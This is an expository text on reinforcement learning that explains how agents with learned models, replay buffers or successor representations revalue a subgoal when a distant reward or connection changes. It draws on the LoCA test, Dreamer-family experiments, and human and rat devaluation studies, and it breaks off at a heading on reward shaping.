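A learned model is the agent's own estimate of where each action leads and what reward it gives. It provides the record of the route that the one-step learner lacks. For the corridor, the model can be a table with ten lines. In line 10, the key leads to state 9 with a reward of 0; in line 9, state 9 leads to state 8 with a reward of 0; and so on down to line 1, where opening the chest ends the episode with a reward of 1. When the agent finds the chest empty, it changes the reward in line 1 to 0. The other nine lines are still correct, so the agent can work out from the table that the key's value is now 0, without going back to the key. Methods differ in which values they recompute and in what order.

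### Dyna

The simplest method is Dyna, which Sutton introduced in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. Dyna applies one learning rule to both real and imagined experience. After each real step, the agent takes k imagined ones. For each, it picks a state and an action, looks up the result in its model, and applies the usual temporal-difference update.

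Suppose the agent has found the chest empty, corrected its model, and now only imagines steps, picking states at random. If it picks state 7 first, nothing changes, because state 6 still has a value of 1. The correction starts when it picks state 1 and spreads to state 2 when it later picks that state. The coin argument still applies, but the chance of heads per imagined step is now 0.01, which is the one-in-ten chance of picking a given state times a step size of 0.1. On average, the key's value is halfway to 0 after about 970 imagined steps. Dyna therefore needs as many updates here as the agent needed without a model, when it made 97 trips of ten steps each, but the agent no longer has to walk those steps.

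The agent can also use a step size of 1 for imagined steps, since this model is deterministic and there is no noise to average out. The whole correction then takes 100 imagined steps on average, because the ten states must come up in turn and each takes an average of ten steps to do so.

Sutton tested Dyna in a small maze with a reward only at the goal. With no imagined steps, each trip added one step to the route the agent had learned. With 100 imagined steps per real step, the agent usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

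He also changed the maze during learning. In one experiment, he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Versions of Dyna that stored a value for each action reliably found the new route after about 800 more steps. In another, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route intact, and only one version found the shortcut. The other versions' models still predicted that the shortcut was blocked, so more imagined steps only confirmed that the old route was best.

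The successful version added a bonus of κ√n to the reward for any action it had not tried for n steps, where κ is a small constant. Imagined updates pass this bonus back like any other reward, so an untried action can attract the agent from far away. Suppose the agent has given up on the corridor for the job that gives a reward of 0.9, and the chest then fills up again. With κ = 0.001, the bonuses for the corridor's ten steps add up to 0.01√n, which exceeds 0.9 after 8,100 steps, and the agent goes back to look. In Sutton's experiment, the agent collected slightly less reward before the shortcut opened because the bonus made it keep retesting poor actions.

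### Prioritized sweeping

Dyna wastes most of its 100 imagined steps on states whose neighbours' values haven't changed yet. In *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moore and Atkeson avoid this with prioritized sweeping, which works backwards from the change. The method keeps a list of each state's predecessors, the states from which the agent has reached it in one step. When a state's value changes, its predecessors join a queue. Each predecessor's priority is the size of the change multiplied by the probability of moving from that predecessor to the changed state. The agent always updates the highest-priority state next.

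In the corridor, the value of state 1 drops by 1 when the chest turns out to be empty, so state 2 joins the queue with priority 1. The agent updates state 2, whose value also drops by 1, and state 3 joins the queue. After ten updates, the key's value is 0, and the agent hasn't taken another step.

Prioritized sweeping also works if the agent has been using the side door. State 3 then has two predecessors, the side door and state 4, and both join the queue. A selective restart would miss state 4 because it follows only the recorded path of recent episodes, whereas prioritized sweeping uses every connection in the model, however long ago the agent last took it.

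Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping with Dyna in a maze of 4,528 states, allowing both ten updates per real step. Prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 steps before 98% of its decisions were the best possible, while the best version of Dyna needed 245,000. When half of the agent's moves went wrong at random, the gap narrowed to 200,000 against 310,000. The mazes didn't change during these runs, so the results measure how fast each method learns from scratch. But as in the corridor, prioritized sweeping has the advantage because it updates a state only when something after it has changed.

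### Full replanning

An agent can also recompute every value after each change. The standard procedure, value iteration, goes through all the states. For each state, it adds each action's predicted reward to the value of the state that action leads to, then sets the state's value to the highest total. It repeats this until no value changes. A single pass from the chest to the key corrects the whole corridor. In the opposite order, each pass corrects only one more state, so it takes ten passes. Large problems can require too much computation for this to be practical, and the best known worst-case guarantees for methods meant to reduce that computation are not much better.

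Alternatively, the agent can store no values. Each time it decides whether to pick up the key, it uses its model to simulate walking to the chest and adds up the predicted rewards. Then only the model can go out of date. But the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so in larger tasks the agent can examine only some of them.

The rockfall is a harder case than the empty chest. After the rockfall, line 5 of the model leads from state 5 back to state 5. Without discounting, each imagined update leaves the value of state 5 at 1, just as a failed real step does. With γ = 0.9, each update reduces that value by a tenth. Value iteration gives the correct value of 0 immediately if it starts from zeros instead of the old values.

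An alarm at the chest can also help an agent with a model revalue the key more accurately. Suppose again that every step adds a random reward of 0.5 or −0.5, and that the agent keeps an average of 1,000 past rewards for each step. After the alarm, the agent discards only the chest's data and averages the rewards from eight new openings. The recomputed value of the key then has a standard deviation of about 0.18, half that of learning from full returns with α = 0.1.

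### The Local Change Adaptation test

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to find out whether agents with learned models do this. They based it on experiments that distinguish planning from habit in humans and animals. The test closely resembles the side-door example, except that the agent also has somewhere better to go.

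The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Around T1 is a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave. All other rewards are 0. The experiment has three phases:

- In phase 1, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent learns from starting points all over the environment, and from most of them it should go to T1.
- In phase 2, T1 pays only 1, while T2 still pays 2. Every episode starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
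- In phase 3, the rewards stay the same and the agent can again explore everywhere.

Changing this one reward changes the best action almost everywhere outside the zone. An agent that plans well should head for T2 from the first episode of phase 3. Van Seijen and colleagues measured how far agents fell short of this as regret, which here means the number of training steps in phase 3, weighted by the share of test runs in which the agent failed to reach T2 in time.

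The table gives results, in thousands of steps, for a grid of 25 by 4 cells. Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning are standard methods that store action values and have no model.

| Method | Regret when learning the second task from scratch | Regret after the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Model with full value iteration | 7.3 | 0 |
| Same model, updating only the current state's value | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
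| Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |

The agent with full value iteration had zero regret even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. It wasn't told that anything had changed, and it had no change detector. With its usual step size of 0.2, the model's estimate for T1 falls from 4 to below 2 after five visits, and replanning then recomputes the values from the new estimate. So an agent with a good model doesn't strictly need a change detector. It only needs to gradually forget old observations of each reward, though a detector can speed up the correction if the step size is small.

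### Why only one of three planners adapts

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that measuring regret in phase 3 has a weakness, because once the agent can start anywhere, even a model-free method will eventually adapt by revisiting every state. They therefore also tested agents during phase 2, regularly freezing their learning and starting them from points all over the environment. They call a method adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return in both phase 1 and phase 2.

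One experiment compared three planners in a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each planner learned its model as a table and recomputed one value per step. The first used a one-step model and updated a randomly chosen state. The second used the same kind of model but updated only the agent's current state. The third updated random states, but its model predicted the state two steps ahead. All three learned about equally well in phase 1, but only the first adapted in phase 2.

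The second planner failed because the agent was always in the zone around T1, so the planner never recomputed the values of states outside that zone, even though its model had the information needed to correct them. Similarly, an agent using the side door could have a perfect model of the corridor and still value the key at 1.

The third planner failed because its model predicts two steps ahead, and the agent freely chooses only the first. The prediction for the second step depends on how the agent behaved when it collected the data. By the end of phase 1, it was almost always heading for T1, so the model predicts that the agent will usually step back after a step towards T2. Planning with this model can't find a route to T2, even if it updates every state.

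Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same effect by varying how many steps ahead a model predicts. When the agent learned from scratch, predicting five steps ahead instead of one reduced regret from 43,000 steps to 34,500. After the local change, however, it raised regret from 1,700 to 34,800. Longer predictions help an agent learn a fixed task for much the same reason as long returns do, but they build the agent's old behaviour into the model.

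The two failed planners also did worse in phase 2 than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while the two planners mostly moved back and forth and got nothing. The planner that updated only the current state probably did so because its new low values inside the zone bordered on old high values outside it. An agent at the border would turn back towards the high values, which would send it to the border again, so correcting only some of the values can be worse than correcting none.

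### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Tables work only for small problems. In larger ones, a neural network has to predict rewards and next states, including for situations the agent has never seen. Researchers applied the LoCA test to three well-known agents of this kind, which were introduced between 2018 and 2020.

MuZero, from DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by searching with a learned model. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine must build momentum to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the agent could reach T2 by almost stopping at the bottom. MuZero's lowest regret after the local change was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ) and an ideal of 0. It adapted faster than a method without a model, but it still needed new experience of the rest of the environment. Wan and colleagues attribute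 this partly to a weakness MuZero shares with the second planner, which is that it updates its value estimates only for states it has visited.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn their models from camera images. PlaNet stores no values and searches through imagined action sequences each time it has to act. DreamerV2 uses imagined sequences to train a policy and a value function. Wan and colleagues tested both on a jointed arm that earns a reward for every moment its tip stays on one of two targets. Both agents learned phase 1 well and failed in phase 2.

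PlaNet stores no values that could go out of date, so its failure had to come from its model or its search. Wan and colleagues examined the rewards the models predicted and found errors that depended on which data the agent kept.

### The replay-buffer dilemma

These agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train their networks on random samples from it. The buffer usually holds as much as possible and drops the oldest records when it is full. This causes a problem in phase 2 because the buffer still holds many records of T1 giving a reward of 4.

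A network trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average of the rewards in its training data. If a fraction p of the records for T1 are new, the prediction is

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

This falls below 2, the reward at T2, only when p is greater than two thirds. Until the agent has two new records of T1 for every old one, its model ranks T1 above T2, so with better planning the agent would only go to T1 more reliably.

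Wan and colleagues also tried deleting the old data when the reward changed. They emptied the buffer at the exact start of each phase, as a perfect change detector would allow, and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. The model then predicted the new reward at T1 correctly, but its reward predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. All the new data came from the zone around T1, and training on those data alone overwrote what the network had learned about everywhere else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

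Changing one entry in a table doesn't affect the others, but a neural network uses the same weights to produce its predictions for all states. The agent therefore has to keep training on old data to preserve its knowledge of places it no longer visits. If the agent in the corridor keeps all its data, its model still predicts some reward in the chest. If it deletes the old data, the model may no longer predict that the key leads to the chest.

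Wan and colleagues got a modified version of Dyna to adapt in Mountain Car. It planned from states the agent had actually visited and used a linear model in which each state shares features with only a few others, so training on one state has little effect on most others. When they replaced the linear functions with neural networks, the method no longer adapted with any buffer size or sampling rule they tried.

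### Local forgetting

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed which records the buffer drops. When a new record arrives and the buffer already holds enough records from similar states, the agent removes the oldest of those similar records. It keeps records from elsewhere, however old. New visits to T1 therefore replace records of the old reward of 4, while data on T2 and the route to it stay in the buffer.

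To decide which states are similar, the agent first acts at random and trains a network to turn each state into a list of numbers, so that states one action apart get similar lists and other states get different ones. Two states are neighbours if the distance between their lists is below a set limit. The agent does not change the network after this initial training.

With this local-forgetting buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted in Mountain Car and in a small grid world that it saw as images. In Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 records at the end. The best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million, and Dyna still failed to adapt with it.

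In the grid world, the two largest ordinary buffers reached nearly the best possible return in phase 2, but only for a while. At first, old records of T1 outweighed the new ones. Later, the buffers held enough new records to correct the reward and still had enough data from elsewhere to preserve the map. As phase 2 went on, data from the zone came to dominate, and performance fell again. A researcher who stopped the experiment while the return was high would have concluded that the ordinary buffers worked.

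PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted once they had a local-forgetting buffer. The table shows what DreamerV2's model predicted at the end of phase 2, when the true rewards were 1 at T1 and 2 at T2.

| Buffer | Predicted reward at T1 | Knowledge of T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, drops the oldest records | about 2.5 | kept, but T1 still looks better |
| Small, drops the oldest records | about 1 | lost |
| Local forgetting | about 1 | kept |

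These two agents train on sequences of steps, so deleting records would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences but blanked out the outdated rewards, so the model could still learn from them where actions lead. The chest's old records need the same treatment, because they still describe the corridor correctly even though the reward they record is wrong.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. Reaching a target with the jointed arm took about 25 actions on average. They expect longer tasks to require better planning as well as a better buffer. If the connections between states also change, states that used to be neighbours may no longer be close, so the agent would have to keep relearning which ones are similar.

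### Detecting the change and correcting one part of the model

Local forgetting works without a change detector, but *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) combines a detector with a model divided into parts. The agent first groups states by the rewards they give, which in the LoCA test always produced three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. Each group has its own list of records and its own part of the network for predicting rewards. A classifier learns which rewards are normal for which states.

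When the reward at T1 is 1 instead of 4, the classifier flags it as abnormal. The agent finds the state's group, deletes only that group's records, which are now wrong, and retrains only that part of the reward model. It then plans with imagined data from all three groups to update its value function, which carries the correction to distant states.

Alver and colleagues added two harder versions of the test. In one, every reward includes random noise. In the other, the zone around T1 also becomes slippery in phase 2, so the agent's moves there fail with probability 0.2. Their agents adapted in all versions, and faster than agents with local forgetting.

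The noise was still small compared with the change. The average reward at T1 fell by 3, which is more than four standard deviations even if the published noise figure of 0.5 is a variance, so a single reward is almost enough to reveal the change. Detecting a smaller shift would need a test that accumulates evidence, like those for bandits. The grouping also suits an environment with two rewarding places better than one where rewards vary gradually from state to state.

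### Tests of later agents

Most later tests of the Dreamer family either let the agent move around freely after the reward changes or change how the environment behaves rather than what it rewards, so they don't directly test whether the agent can revalue places it no longer visits.

In *Adaptive World Models*, Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024) trained simulated animals and robots on tasks whose rewards kept changing, for instance from one target running speed to another. An ordinary Dreamer agent failed in every case. A modified version did much better by inferring the current task from its most recent steps and rewards and feeding that inference to its model, policy and value function.

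This gives the agent a different way to revalue a subgoal. An agent that had often seen both full and empty chests could learn a separate value for the key in each situation. When it found the chest empty, it would infer which situation it was in, and the key's value would switch at once, without passing a correction back along the corridor. But the agent must have learned about both situations in training. In the experiments, each change came from a range of tasks the agent had trained on, so the results don't show what it would do after an unfamiliar change.

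Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, includes a test in which a key loses its use. At first only a yellow key opens a door on the way to the goal, and later only a blue key does. DreamerV2 adapted to this change and to harmless lava becoming dangerous. But when dangerous lava became safe and opened a shortcut, DreamerV2 never found it. Sutton's agents without an exploration bonus had the same problem in 1990.

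Several studies have examined changes in an environment's dynamics, meaning how it responds to actions. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to control a model car. The agent needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real car, and 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics. The study leaves changes in reward to future work. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) tests a simulated walker whose torso becomes three or five times heavier.

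### Changepoint-Aware World Models

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, added a change detector to DreamerV3. The agent's model already computes how badly it predicts the next state, and the detector applies a cumulative-sum test to this error. The error also drifts while the agent is still learning, so the detector compares each new value with the average and standard deviation of the last 100 or so. If z is the number of standard deviations by which the new error exceeds that average, the running total follows the rule

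S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds 8. The detector gets one value every 100 frames of simulation. If the error jumps to three standard deviations above the average and stays there, S grows by 2.5 each time and passes 8 at the fourth value, or after about 400 frames.

After an alarm, the agent cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 records to the latest 10,000. It keeps its networks, including the policy and the value function, and continues training on the remaining data. Yang compared this with continuing as before and with resetting the part of the model that predicts dynamics to an untrained state. The task was to make a simulated figure walk, and the change either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the figure's motors.

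The table shows the average return per episode after gravity doubled.

| Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all data | 268 | 256 |
| Restart the dynamics model | 171 | 441 |
| Keep the model, cut the buffer | 323 | 459 |

Cutting the buffer led to the fastest recovery. The restarted model eventually did about as well, but it first had to relearn the dynamics. The agent that kept all its data never recovered. Results for the weakened motors were similar, with 467 against 173 in the later period.

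For these comparisons, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. In separate runs with doubled gravity, the detector triggered the response 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarms. The agent then gained about as much as it had with perfect timing. These results come from one task, with three runs per condition that all started from the same trained agent.

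Deleting old data hurt performance when the change was milder. After gravity rose by half, the agent that kept everything recovered to a return of about 900, close to its level before the change, while the one that cut its buffer levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still useful. Yang suggests matching the amount of forgetting to the size of the change. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that age is a useful guide to which records to drop after a permanent change, but is less useful when old conditions return.

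Yang's detector would probably not notice that the chest is now empty, because it monitors errors in predicting the next state, and opening an empty chest ends the episode just as opening a full one did. To detect the change, the agent would have to apply the same test to its reward predictions.

Even with that test, cutting the buffer could make matters worse. Doubled gravity affects every step the figure takes, so all the old records are out of date, whereas an empty chest makes only one kind of record wrong. If the agent had used the side door for its last 10,000 steps, the cut would delete every record of states 4 to 10. The key would then keep its old value in the value function, and the agent would have no data to correct it.

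## Storing where a state leads apart from what it pays

An agent with a learned model can recompute the key's value, but only if it plans from the right states with the right data. Using a stored value takes no planning, but the value goes out of date. As a compromise, an agent can split each stored value into two parts and update them separately. The first part, called the successor representation, records which states the agent expects to visit, and the second records the reward in each state. According to *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993, and it suits sets of tasks in which the connections between states stay the same while the rewards differ.

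### Expected visits times rewards

The successor representation is a table, M, with a row and a column for every state. The entry M(s, j) is the number of visits the agent expects to make to state j if it starts in state s, with each visit shrunk by γ for every step of delay. Starting in a state counts as a visit to it. A separate list, r, holds the reward the agent expects in each state. The value of state s is then

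V(s) = Σ M(s, j) r(j)

where the sum runs over all states j. For all the states together, this is V = Mr. *Reward Bases* derives it from the definition of value. Let T be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's present policy. The expected rewards are r now, γTr after one step, γ²T²r after two, and so on, so

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r

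Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves r as it is. The part in brackets is M, and it contains no rewards.

In the corridor, the agent passes through each state once on its way from the key to the chest, so with γ = 1 the key's row of M is ten 1s. The list r has a 1 for state 1, where the agent opens the chest, and a 0 for each of the other nine states. Multiplying and adding gives the key a value of 1. When the chest becomes empty, the agent changes r(1) to 0, and the same calculation immediately gives the key a value of 0, however far the key is from the chest.

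This assumes that the agent replaces r(1) all at once, as it could after an alarm from a detector at the chest. If it corrects r(1) gradually with α = 0.1, the first empty chest lowers r(1) to 0.9, and the values of all ten states drop to 0.9. They are halfway to 0 after seven episodes, just as with full returns. But full returns correct only the states the agent visited in that episode. Correcting r(1) lowers the key's value even if the agent has been using the side door and hasn't been near the key, because the key's value depends on the same r(1).

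Storing M takes more memory than storing the values alone. The corridor needs 100 entries in M instead of ten values, and a table for a million states would need a trillion entries.

### The rockfall

The agent can learn M with the temporal-difference rule, by counting visits to a state instead of rewards:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. Each update moves a state's row of M towards the next state's row, so a change in the connections between states spreads through M as slowly as a change in reward spreads through the values of a one-step learner.

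Suppose the rockfall blocks the way from state 5 to state 4. The reward at the chest is still 1, so r is correct. But the key's row of M still has a 1 for each of the four states beyond the rocks, including state 1, so the key keeps its value of 1. Nothing changes until the time limit ends the episode. Then the entries in row 5 for those four states fall by a tenth, and the correction starts to move back toward the key. In terms of the coin used earlier, it takes six heads to get there, so the key's value is halfway to 0 after 57 blocked episodes, the same number as for a one-step learner with no M.

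### Why M depends on the old policy

M can also be wrong when every connection is as it was. The table T, from which M comes, already includes the agent's own choices:

T(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

The sum is over actions a, where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy picks a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. So M records where the agent's usual behaviour leads, not everywhere it could go.

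Suppose the agent has always walked past a cupboard next to state 5. One day it starts an episode inside the cupboard and finds a reward of 5. It now has the right reward for every state, and the corridor hasn't changed. But the key's row of M has a 0 for the cupboard, so the key's value is still 1 when it should be 5. The row will be correct only after the agent has changed its route and relearned M along the way.

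The same thing would happen in the Local Change Adaptation test, where the reward at one end point, T1, drops from 4 to 1 while the reward at the other, T2, stays at 2. An agent that had always gone to T1 would correctly lower the value of distant states from 4 to 1. It would not find out that it could get 2 by going to T2, because its M predicts that it will end up at T1. The planner that used a two-step model failed for much the same reason.

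One remedy is to store predictions for several policies and, in each state, take the action that looks best under any of them. Carvalho and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. It would work here if the agent had kept a second M from when it used to walk to T2. The resulting route can switch between policies, so it need not match any one of them. But the agent still judges each action by what would follow under a single stored policy.

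### A deep version

Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) replaced the table with neural networks in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*. One network turns the image on the screen into a list of features. A second predicts how much of each feature the agent will meet from now on if it takes a given action, the counterpart of a row of M. A list of weights, w, gives the reward for each feature, so the value of an action is the sum of the predicted features, each multiplied by its weight.

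The agent learned the best route through a small maze in which each step gave a reward of −0.5, stepping on water gave −1 and reaching the goal gave 1. The goal's reward was then raised to 3, and only w was retrained. The estimated value of the best action in the maze's bottom-left corner quickly reached its new level, while the network that predicts future features stayed unchanged.

This was an easy case because the goal stayed where it was and a larger reward there gave the agent no reason to change its route, so the old predictions of where it would go were still right. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured a value estimate rather than a change in behaviour. Features create a difficulty that a table doesn't have, because a new weight for the goal's features also changes the predicted reward in any other place that shares them.

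### Changed rewards and changed connections in people

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that temporal-difference learning can respond sensibly to a change in a distant reward if it works with the successor matrix M. Psychologists long treated such responses in people and animals as a sign of planning. To distinguish planning from learning with M, an experimenter has to change the connections between states as well as the reward.

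*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that changes either the rewards or where the states lead. People first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences again from the second picture on, with one change. Either the two rewards have been swapped, or the second picture of each sequence now leads to the third picture of the other. Finally, people say which of the two first pictures they prefer. Either change reverses the right answer, even though people haven't seen the first pictures since the change.

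The table shows whether each kind of agent should change its preference. The last row is a condition from a second experiment, which works like the cupboard.

| What changed | Stored values only | M and r | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final rewards | no | yes | yes |
| The connections to the final states | no | no | yes |
| A new reward makes a different later choice best | no | no | yes |

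In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 games each: eight with swapped rewards, eight with swapped connections and four with no change. They had to say whether each picture showed a face, a scene or an object, to keep their attention on the task. Their preferences shifted more after a change in rewards than after a change in connections (p < 0.01). But the shift after a change in connections was far larger than in the games with no change (p < 0.001), where it was close to zero. People also took longer to answer after the connections had changed.

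None of the three columns fits this pattern. People who relied only on M and r would have ignored the changed connections, and people who always planned with a full model would have done equally well in both conditions. A mixture of the two strategies fit the data well. It would also explain the slower answers if people switched to planning when M failed.

The second experiment addressed the possibility that people simply find new connections harder to learn than new rewards. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not initially learned the right choices. The remaining 88 moved a figure through the rooms of a castle, choosing a door in the first room and another in the second. In the new condition, a large reward appeared behind a door that people previously had no reason to choose, so they only had to learn about reward. They still did worse than when the existing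 rewards changed. In the published regression, the odds of switching to the better first door were about 2.2 times as high after a simple change in reward as after a change in connections, and 1.9 times as high as after the new reward behind the neglected door. The last two conditions did not differ reliably.

I expect someone who plans incompletely to struggle with the last condition too, because they must work out a new choice in the second room before they can revalue the first.

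Such a planner could produce the same results without storing M. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, there is plenty of behavioural and neural evidence that people and animals use M, but nobody yet knows how they acquire it.

### Devalued food in rats

Experiments on rats usually change how much a food is worth. The rats first learn to press a lever for the food. The experimenter then devalues the food, either by pairing it with illness from a lithium chloride injection or by letting the rats eat until they have had enough of it. Finally, in what psychologists call an extinction test, the rats can press the lever again but no food comes. If each press delivered the devalued food, the rats could learn from that directly. When no food comes, they will press less only if they connect the lever with what the food is worth now.

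Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trace the first result of this kind with illness to Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets and then became ill after eating them on several occasions. In the extinction test, they pressed less than rats that had received the pellets and the illness at separate times. The lever had lost some of its value, but the rats had already experienced the changed outcome, because they tasted the pellets again at each new pairing. Rats in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* had also experienced the change, since they had just eaten their fill of one food when they strongly preferred the lever for another.

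Lever pressing doesn't always respond like this. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises a finding by Adams that rats adjust after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, which is the usual evidence for habits. However, in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) found that rats adjusted in the middle of training but not early or late, although they had all spent an hour eating before the test.

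*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports a more extreme case in rats that had received amphetamine before training. After the food was paired with illness, the rats went to the food tray less often but pressed the lever as much as ever. When pressing brought the devalued food again, one group soon pressed less. Another group, which had received a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, pressed about as often as rats whose food was still good, so even getting the devalued food did not reduce the lever's value for them.

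### Chains of two actions

The nearest animal counterpart to the key and the chest is a task in which a rat has to perform one action before another will bring food. In a 1995 experiment of this kind by Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson, rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the other way round, to get food pellets. Feeding the rats their ordinary diet until they were full reduced the second action, but it reduced the first only in rats that had already eaten the pellets while full.

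Balleine and colleagues repeated this in 2005 with illness instead of a full stomach. Sixteen thirsty rats learned the two actions for water over 15 sessions, then had a single half-hour session in which the actions earned sugar water. Half the rats received lithium chloride right after that session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In the extinction test the next day, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had been injected right after the session performed the second action much less.

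In a second experiment, all 16 rats became ill right after the sugar session. The next day, the experimenters removed the lever and the chain and gave half the rats 30 small portions of sugar water and the other half plain water. In the test that followed, only the rats that had tasted sugar after their illness performed the first action less.

| Contact with the sugar since the illness | First action | Second action |
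|---|---|---|
| None | no change | fell |
| Tasted it with the lever and chain removed | fell | fell |
| Earned it again with the two actions | fell | fell |

The middle row shows that temporal-difference learning can't explain the top row, even though the top row looks like a correction stuck one step from the reward. The rats had no chance to perform either action between tasting the sugar and the test, so no error could have passed from the second action to the first. They still performed the first action less often, as they would if they stored something like M and r and learned the new r only by tasting the sugar. Rats that planned would do the same, because the connections had not changed.

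But then performance of the second action should not have fallen before the rats tasted the sugar either. Balleine and colleagues suggest two processes. The lever or chain nearest the reward becomes a signal for it, and illness directly weakens that signal's effect on behavior. The first action is too far from the reward for this, and depends instead on the value the rat has learned by tasting. They cite as support a 2003 experiment by Corbit and Balleine, in which a separate signal for food made rats perform the second action more, but not the first. They also consider a single process, in which the first action is tied to fainter features of the sugar that become unpleasant only when the rat tastes them again. The experiments had eight rats in each group and only two actions in the sequence, and they do not settle which explanation is right.

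In the early 1990s, Rescorla got a result that seemed to show tasting was unnecessary. Hungry rats earned pellets with one action and sugar water with another, and pairing one of these rewards with illness just once reduced how often the rats performed the action that had earned it. Balleine and colleagues attribute the difference to the equipment. In their earlier experiments, rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever was the first of two actions. Rescorla's boxes did not require this push, so pressing the lever was the last action. When Balleine's group removed the panel, lever pressing also began to respond directly to changes in hunger.

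### When a signal's signal loses its meaning

Animals also learn chains of signals, which is called second-order conditioning. If a light regularly comes before food, and a tone then regularly comes before the light, the tone can produce a response even though it has never come before food. University of Alberta's *Study 5* (1997), a course exercise, explains how Rizley and Rescorla tested this in 1972. After training, they presented the first signal (the light, in this example) on its own until it lost its effect. The response to the second signal, the tone, was unaffected. The animals had experienced this change in the light many times, but never after hearing the tone. Rizley and Rescorla concluded that the animals had linked the tone directly to a response.

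The successor representation offers another explanation for why responses to the tone survived. Presenting the light alone changes where the light leads but not the value of the food. The tone's row of M would still predict food until the tone was presented again. However, Balleine and colleagues cite work by Holland and Rescorla in 1975 in which second-order responses also survived a loss in the value of the food itself. An agent that used M and r would have adjusted to that loss once it had learned the food's new value. A plain stored value for the tone, or a direct link from the tone to a response, fits both results.

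In other experiments, however, the earlier link in a chain lost much of its value when the later one did, as planning with a model would produce. Pigeons that had learned to respond to a second-order signal responded to it much less after the first signal had lost its effect. People did something similar in a task with two settings, where the first signal still led to the outcome in only one. They responded strongly to the second signal in that setting and weakly in the other.

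Individual animals also differ in whether they adjust when food loses its value. When a lever signals food, some rats go to the food cup and others go to the lever itself. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* found that rats that first went to the cup made fewer approaches once they were full, even after long training. The researchers had expected long training to remove this effect. Earlier work had found that rats drawn to the lever did not adjust.

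### Signals that work as rewards

A signal for food can also become a conditioned reinforcer, meaning an animal will learn a new action just to produce the signal. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, found that animals still learn such actions after the food has lost its value. The signal kept enough value to reinforce a new action, which the persistence of an old habit would not explain.

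How strongly this counts against M and r depends on what the animals had experienced since the food was devalued. If they had not tasted it again, the signal may have kept its value for the same reason as the first action in the chain, and tasting the food might have removed that value. If they had tasted it and knew it was bad, multiplying expected visits by current rewards would have given the signal no value, so its value would have to come from either an old stored value or the signal itself having become a reward.

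## When a subgoal's worth is stored as a reward

In a machine, a subgoal can become a reward in itself because the designer writes its worth directly into the reward function.

Designers do this because an agent that gets a reward only at the chest has to complete all ten steps by luck before it has anything to learn from. An extra reward for picking up the key helps from the first step. Researchers call this reward shaping. The form of the extra reward determines what happens after the chest becomes empty.

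### A bonus for the key

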